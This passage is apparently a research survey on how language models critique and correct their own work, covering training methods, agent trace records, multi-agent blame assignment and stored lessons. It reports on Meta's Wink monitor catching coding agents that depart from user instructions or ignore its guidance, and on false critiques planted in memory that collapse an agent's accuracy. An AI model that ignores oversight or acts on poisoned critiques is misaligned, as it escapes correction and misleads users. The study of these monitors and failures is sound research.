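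SCoRe therefore uses fresh attempts throughout training. Its first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. The second stage trains both attempts, with a bonus for progress from one to the next. On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by about 4.4 points afterward. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from eliminating the original loss, but the model did learn to revise usefully from its own output and an answer checker, without a critic or labeled critiques.

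Bao and colleagues report a distribution shift in critiques as well. After three rounds of training, DeepSeek-Math judged second-round solutions with 27.8% accuracy and its own third-round solutions with 20.1%. But the models from all three rounds did worst on the third-round solutions, and the third-round model was the best of them, so the errors in those solutions may have been harder to find.

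Later reasoning models strengthened the case for training on outcomes. Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaAct-RL* that DeepSeek-R1 showed outcome rewards alone can bring out different kinds of reasoning, including "aha" moments. This supports the performance argument for merged loops, which is that one model and one stream are enough, nobody has to define a good critique, and more training improves solving and revising together. Kang and colleagues' results fit this argument, since training on solutions with more checking mostly improved the first answers.

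Training may be able to credit individual parts of a response even when critique and correction are merged in one stream. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) estimates, at each token, how promising the response is so far. In a problem about packing squares, the estimate rose when the model withdrew the answer 1 and wrote 1/2. In a counting problem, it fell at a wrong formula, before the model gave its final answer. These are chosen examples, but they suggest that training could reward a useful revision without a separate critique.

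#### SCOP against SCoRe

Bao and colleagues compared SCOP, their method with a separate critique reward, with their own version of SCoRe. Both methods used 32 samples and nearly the same amount of generated text per training step. SCOP's average accuracy was 5.8 points higher for DeepSeek-Math-7B and 4.5 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. For DeepSeek on MATH, most of the difference came from SCOP making fewer correct answers wrong during revision, 3.0% of all answers against 5.1% with SCoRe. SCOP also corrected slightly more wrong answers, 7.2% against 6.4%. For Qwen, SCOP corrected more answers than SCoRe, 11.7% against 7.9%, but also made slightly more correct answers wrong.

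This is the closest thing to a direct test of separate against merged rewards, but the critique reward may not explain the whole lead. When Bao and colleagues sampled only one critique and one correction, the success rate came from a single retry instead of an average over several. SCOP still scored 50.3% on MATH and SCoRe 37.5%, a wider gap than with full sampling. One possible reason is that SCOP starts with supervised training on critiques from a 72-billion-parameter model that was shown the right solutions, while SCoRe was designed to work without such help. The paper also gives two figures for SCOP with DeepSeek on MATH, 60.4% and 57.4%, and the lower one would nearly halve the lead there.

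### Critiquing as a move within one stream

MetaAct-RL, a method from Xi and colleagues, partly separates critique from correction. It keeps forward reasoning, critiquing and refining in one stream but treats them as distinct actions, which the model can choose at any step. The model first learns from examples that contain all three. Reinforcement learning then rewards the final answer.

As the model trained with a plain outcome reward, critiques fell from 31.9% to 25.4% of its moves and refinements from 2.7% to 1.2%. *R³L* (2026) also reports that models can lose their skill at reflecting during reinforcement learning, and counters this with extra supervised training on verified corrections. An outcome reward alone evidently doesn't preserve critiquing, even in a model that has already learned to do it.

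Xi and colleagues added a bonus for long responses that end in a right answer and a penalty for long ones that end in a wrong answer. They also started half of the training runs immediately after a wrong step, so the model had to notice the error and recover. With both changes, critiques rose to 37.2% of moves and refinements to 8.8%.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. In the middle column, the model revises its whole solution once, whether it is right or wrong.

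| Model | Forward reasoning only | One revision of the whole solution | MetaAct-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.2 | 37.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 57.8 | 60.7 |

The restart point seems to matter. On MATH, the smaller model scored 25.0% with restarts after an error, 23.0% with restarts at an ordinary reasoning step, and 23.3% with no restarts. The differences are small, but the other two tests in this comparison point the same way.

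Other parts of the advantage have little to do with critiquing. The initial examples alone brought the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1%, better than reinforcement learning with forward reasoning only. Length also matters. On AIME 2024, MetaAct-RL raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 28.3% to 35.8%, but another method with a length-based reward reached 33.3%. On AIME 2025, the gain was just over one point.

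MetaAct-RL's list of separate moves is also of limited help in attributing a result to critique or refinement. Xi and colleagues smoothed the training examples so that the moves run into one another, and in their sample response only phrases such as "Wait, let's check this calculation" mark the start of a critique. The reward doesn't distinguish the moves either, so a false critique followed by a refinement that happens to be right still gets full credit.

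### The missing comparison

A fair test would start from one model and give each method the same tasks, the same access to correct answers and the same amount of generated text. One copy would write critiques and corrections in a single stream and learn from outcomes. A second would also receive a separate reward for its critiques, and a third would receive the same rewards attached to critiques of other answers. None of these studies includes all three. The test would also need stronger models, because stronger correctors may depend less on critiques and so gain less from this training. Apart from Gemma 4 31B, the models that learned from critiques had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

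The test should also measure whether the critiques become more accurate. Nearly all the results above are scores for answers, drafts or completed tasks. Bensal and colleagues examined the reflections and found them shorter, clearer and more general after training. But a general reminder, such as "use every number exactly once", can raise the success rate of retries without identifying what went wrong in a particular attempt.

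## Separate records in running agents

Judging whether a critique identified what went wrong in an attempt requires a record of that attempt. Reconstructing one from an ordinary log is slow and unreliable, so some developers have their agents save attempts and critiques separately as they work. This usually takes extra model calls, and a false critique, once stored, can spoil later tasks.

### What to record

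The minimal trace contains the task, action, critique and correction. An agent's action also depends on things the trace leaves out, such as the files and settings at that moment, and a critique combines several claims that can be wrong independently. A record that supports attribution therefore needs about eight fields.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Meta that couldn't run a project's tests because it had called the command line with the wrong arguments. A monitoring system advised it to run a setup script, `activate.sh`, before the tests, and this worked. The table adapts this case, adding invented details and changing the ending so that the tests fail again.

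| Field | Entry | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Action and state | Step 12: `pytest`, in a new shell, on a saved version of the code | A fault that arose only after the action |
| Evidence consulted | The error message ("module not found") and the project's setup notes | An error missed because the critic lacked the evidence |
| Error location | Step 12 | Error wrongly located |
| Claimed cause | The shell hasn't loaded the project's settings | Cause misdiagnosed |
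| Proposed fix | Run `activate.sh`, then run the tests again | Unsuitable fix proposed |
| Exact change made | `bash activate.sh`, then `pytest` | Good critique ignored or badly carried out |
| Check result | "Module not found", both before and after | Correct work damaged |
| Versions | Critic, corrector and prompts, each with a version number | A difference between runs due to a new model or prompt |

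The corrector ran `bash activate.sh`, which opens a second shell, loads the settings there and closes it, so the first shell never receives them. `source activate.sh` would have loaded them into the first shell. A summary such as "ran the setup script, tests still fail" would leave out the exact command and make the diagnosis look wrong. With the command on record, a developer can restore the saved state and try `source activate.sh` instead. If the tests then start, the critic had the right cause and the corrector carried out the fix badly. The developer might also blame the critic for not giving the full command. The developer can't tell from the record which of them is at fault, but changing either the critic or the corrector would solve the problem.

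Empty fields can also reveal an error the critic missed. If the critic had approved the command, the location and cause would be blank even though the check failed.

The system has to save the critic's entries before the corrector acts. A model that fills in the form afterwards has access to the result of the revision and can supply a cause that fits it. The critic may also fill in every field just because the form has a space for it, so it needs the option of marking the cause as unknown. The system should label entries added later as such.

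### Blame in a pipeline of roles

A pipeline of separate roles produces part of such a record by design. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests one on multiple-choice questions with eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Planner proposes an answer, an Executor solves the question after seeing the Planner's answer, and a Critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. Each role passes on its answer in a fixed format, and the system saves all three.

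When the final answer is wrong, a program compares the saved answers with the answer key and assigns blame:

- If the Executor was right, the Critic gets the blame.
- If the Planner was right and the Executor wrong, the Executor gets the blame.
- If both were wrong, the Planner gets the blame.

The last rule attributes errors to the Planner even though the Executor and the Critic also failed to catch them. Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecovered failures start with the Planner, but this rule would produce much the same result in any pipeline whose later roles seldom change an answer. The rule also requires an answer key, which a working system doesn't have, though Barrak suggests substitutes such as software tests or a second model.

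The Critic in this pipeline is a corrector, since it outputs a new answer. The record contains no separate critique, so it can't show whether the Critic missed an error or detected it and produced another wrong answer. It still shows how often each role corrected or worsened the answer it received.

| Role and model | Repairs (%) | Damage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Executor, Claude | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| Executor, GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.3 |
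| Executor, Gemini | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Critic, GPT-4o | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Critic, Claude | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Critic, Gemini | 2.7 | 0.3 |

These percentages appear to be shares of all questions, including those already answered correctly, and they match whole numbers of cases only for AGIEval, a set of exam questions. A model that receives more wrong answers has more to repair. As a Planner on AGIEval, GPT-4o was wrong 40% of the time and Gemini 7%. After adjusting for each Planner's average error rate, Claude as Executor repaired about 49% of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. Claude stays first, but Gemini moves ahead of GPT-4o.

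Barrak also compared this pipeline with a simpler one without structured handoffs. The largest gain came on PythonIO, a set of programming questions, where three copies of Claude went from 61.4% to 97.6%. Barrak credits the handoffs, but most of the gain must have come from whatever improved the first answer, perhaps a better prompt or a more readable format. Claude's answers as Planner were already about 96% right before any handoff, while Claude alone with the baseline prompt scored only 53.5%. The later roles contributed more on AGIEval, where GPT-4o's first answers were about 60% right and a pipeline of three GPT-4o copies finished at 77.2%.

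The pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the median time per question rose from about 2 seconds in the lightest setups to 20–25 in the heaviest. Nearly all of the increase must come from making three calls, because saving three letters takes almost no time. With the strongest model, the extra calls raised scores only slightly. Three copies of Gemini beat one by 1.1 points on AGIEval and 0.7 on LogiQA, a logic test, and tied with it on PythonIO.

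Structured handoffs slightly lowered accuracy in a few combinations. Barrak attributes this to later agents having less room to work in. That is plausible, since a fixed format can drop context the next role needs, but the largest drop was 2.3 points, or six questions. A narrow handoff can also help by keeping failed attempts out of the next role's context.

### Redirecting coding agents at Meta

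Wink, a monitoring system at Meta, adds an observer without dividing the agent's work. Every few steps, this second model reads the run so far and returns the type of misbehaviour, if any, with its reasoning and some guidance. The system inserts the guidance into the agent's context, where the user doesn't see it. The observer loses no context at a handoff because it reads the whole run, but it has to reread a longer run each time.

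Nanda and colleagues distinguish between departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated failures to use tools correctly. Classifiers flagged at least one of these problems in 29% of about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary use. The researchers allowed up to 20% of each classifier's alarms to be false.

They then examined 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. A judge model checked over the next 15 steps whether the agent had stopped misbehaving and was making progress. It counted the agent as recovered in 91% of runs with one intervention and 79% of runs with several. When the researchers checked some of these verdicts by hand, about 86% of the recoveries were genuine, which would reduce the 91% to about 78% if the judge had missed no real recoveries. More important, these rates include agents that would have recovered anyway. The agent doesn't wait for the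 observer, so sometimes it had already recovered when the guidance arrived.

A comparison on live traffic gives a better idea of the effect. In one group of runs, Wink only detected misbehaviour, and in another it also gave guidance. The observer flagged misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks in the first group and 15.1% in the second, a reduction of about a fifth. The reported statistical significance is probably overstated, because the analysis treats several checks of the same run as independent.

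In a separate 15-day trial, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These gains are small but come from real work by thousands of developers. Nanda and colleagues don't say whether the token figure includes the observer's own calls, and none of the measures shows whether the finished code was better.

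The record kept the guidance as a separate item, so the team could also find out why some agents failed to recover. Four people sorted a sample of these runs by cause. The agent ignored the guidance in 37% of them and stopped too early in 22%, while the editor or a tool failed in 19%. The rest involved hard merge conflicts or agents that misjudged their own state. A better detector would not help with the 37%, because those agents already had guidance and did not follow it.

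### Keeping critiques for later tasks

An agent can also carry critiques over from one attempt to the next. In *Reflexion* (2023), the agent turns the score from a failed attempt into a written summary and reads it before trying again. After 12 rounds, this had raised success in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The summary is a single block of text, and only the result of the next attempt tests it, so attributing that result to the critique or the correction is as hard as with any whole-loop score.

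Developers still use the method. The version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) writes a new plan whenever an evaluator gives an action a score of zero, and keeps the latest three. This limits the amount of rereading, but the newest plan replaces the oldest even if the oldest is right and the newest is wrong.

#### Explanations and general lessons

In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, the agent reuses critiques that record the verdict, the rationale and the general lesson separately. For each new question, it reads the five most similar old questions with their critiques, plus a summary of all the critiques. Across six models and seven sets of questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points compared with no memory. Showing old questions with only their right answers raised it by 3.5 points, so the critiques added 4.6.

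The researchers also stored only the rationale or only the general lesson. The table shows average percent accuracy across the seven sets of questions.

| Model | Rationale only | Lesson only | Full critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.8 | 59.9 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.2 | 63.9 | 66.9 |

The rationale was more useful than the lesson for all three models. On average, the full critique was no better than the rationale alone, although GPT-5 did best with the full critique on four of the seven sets. The paper recommends storing both the rationale and the lesson for broader coverage. An agent that keeps only general lessons loses the rationale, which is also the part that someone can check against the original case.

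False critiques can greatly reduce an agent's accuracy. The researchers had the critic argue for a wrong answer, then gave its critique to the agent along with the same question. On a sorting task, GPT-5 scored 81.6% without memory, 100% with a true critique and 26.0% with a false one. On technical medical statements, a false critique lowered its score from 70.0% to 0.4%. In normal use, a stored critique concerns a similar question and should have less influence. But GPT-5 couldn't be relied on to reject false critiques, so critiques have to be checked before they are stored.

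Writing the critiques takes computation, but reasoning models wrote about a third less when they read critiques instead of old questions and answers. On the sorting task, GPT-5 had to answer 759 later questions before this reduction offset the text it generated to write the critiques. On the medical statements, the reduction never offset it. These figures count only the text the model writes, not the stored critiques it has to read each time.

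#### Guidance at uncertain steps

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the mistakes of web-search agents in three fields: the behaviour and state, the reason it was a mistake, and guidance. In one case, an agent found the company that designed a website but shortened the company's name, so the answer didn't match the right one. The guidance is to copy the full name from the source. A large model wrote these records by comparing failed runs with successful ones, so it knew the outcome when it filled in the reasons.

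During a new task, the system measures the agent's uncertainty about each next token and averages it over the step. If the average is high, a second model reads the situation, selects relevant records and writes guidance for that step. Average accuracy on four web benchmarks rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 45.3% for Qwen3-32B.

The stored records explain only part of the improvement. On the benchmark GAIA, Qwen3-8B scored 29.1% without help, 30.9% when the system inserted the most similar record unchanged, and 36.9% when the second model wrote new guidance. Much of the accuracy remained when Zhang and colleagues removed the second model's records. That model had 235 billion parameters, but its size doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because guidance from a model with only 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3-32B's GAIA score by 5.2 points. Some of the benefit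 may come from the interruption itself, since guidance after a final answer makes the agent continue working, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test an interruption without advice. The full system increased the average time per GAIA question from 67 to 128 seconds.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

None of these systems checks a lesson at the decision it came from. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, do this with a method called Anchor:

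1. After a task, the model reads the whole run and its outcome. It picks up to five important decisions and labels each as right or wrong.
2. It writes a short lesson about each decision.
3. The system restores the text that the model had before the decision and computes the probability of each available action, once without the lesson and once with it.
4. The system stores the lesson if it changes the probabilities enough and in the right direction.

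Let $P_0$ be the probabilities without the lesson, $P_m$ the probabilities with it, and $a^*$ the action the agent originally took. The change in that action's probability is

$$\Delta p=P_m(a^*)-P_0(a^*)$$

If the decision was right, $\Delta p$ must be at least 0.04 and $a^*$ must be the most likely action with the lesson. If it was wrong, the probability must fall by at least 0.10 or some other action must become the most likely. The overall shift must also reach a minimum. With $\bar P$ as the average of $P_0$ and $P_m$, the shift is

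$$M=\frac12\sum_a P_0(a)\log_2\frac{P_0(a)}{\bar P(a)}+\frac12\sum_a P_m(a)\log_2\frac{P_m(a)}{\bar P(a)}$$

$M$ is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no action in common. The minimum is 0.05 for right decisions and 0.12 for wrong ones. Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues examined barely changed the probabilities.

A lesson that causes only a small shift can have only a limited effect at that decision. Yin and colleagues prove that it can change the expected reward by at most $B\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot M}$, where $B$ is the difference in expected reward between the best and worst available actions. At the 0.05 threshold, this limit is about 26% of $B$, so the filter may discard some lessons that would have made a modest difference.

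#### Two lessons about the same decision

In one household task, the agent has to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp. It starts in the middle of the room and correctly goes to desk 1, where it finds them. One lesson about this decision describes going to desk 1 as the way to reach both objects. With this lesson, the probability of going somewhere rises from 0.835 to 0.995.

The other lesson begins "You have successfully navigated to desk 1" and advises the agent to check that the clock is in view. It lowers the probability from 0.835 to 0.148, and the model is then more likely to look around from where it is. The advice would be sensible one step later, but the lesson describes the move as already completed, an easy mistake for a model writing with hindsight. A reader might well accept both lessons, but the second fails the test.

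The accepted lesson also contains hindsight, since the agent couldn't have known beforehand that the clock was on desk 1. In another room it might be somewhere else. Replaying the original decision can't reveal this problem, because the clock is on desk 1 in every replay. A lesson that only names the right action should pass this test easily, much as a critique that gives away the answer earns a high reward in training.

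In a second case, the error was a wrong decision. An agent that had to heat an apple opened the microwave, put the apple in and closed the door, but never used the simulator's separate "heat" command and ran out of steps. The lesson, to use that command immediately, lowers the probability of opening the microwave from 0.935 to 0.005 and raises that of heating from 0.060 to 0.988. But the prompt for finding errors already contained the rule that this task doesn't require opening the microwave. The case therefore shows that a sound lesson can change a decision, but it is little evidence that the agent could have found the cause unaided.

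#### Results on new tasks

Yin and colleagues built up the memory on one set of tasks and tested it on others. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B on 402 household tasks.

| Lessons in memory | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2 |
| All | 73.4 |
| Those with a large enough shift | 74.9 |
| Those that pass both tests, from wrong decisions only | 83.8 |
| Those that pass both tests, from right decisions only | 86.8 |
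| Those that pass both tests, from either kind | 96.3 |

Most of the improvement came from checking the direction of the change, and the final memory held 41% fewer lessons than a memory that kept them all. But other systems did well without such a test. Reflexion completed 91.8% of the tasks, and SimpleMem, the best competitor, completed 92.5%, 15 tasks fewer than Anchor. The test helped so much partly because Anchor's unfiltered lessons were worse than what the other systems stored.

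The advantage was larger on WebShop, the simulated online store, where the average score was 73.5 with Anchor, 62.7 with the best competing method, and 46.0 without memory. Even counting the replays used to test the lessons, Anchor used 59% fewer tokens on WebShop than Reflexion, and its agent needed about 5 steps per task instead of 17.

The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which some commercial models don't provide, and a list of the actions available at each step. In the household tasks, it scores only the first token of each action, which is in effect the verb. Going to desk 1 and going to the fridge therefore count as the same action, and a lesson that sends the agent to the wrong place can pass.

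The labels are a more basic weakness, because the model itself labels decisions as right or wrong in hindsight. If it labels a mistake as right, a lesson that encourages the same mistake will pass the test. Continuing the replays to the end of the task would show whether the lesson improves the outcome, but would take many more model calls.
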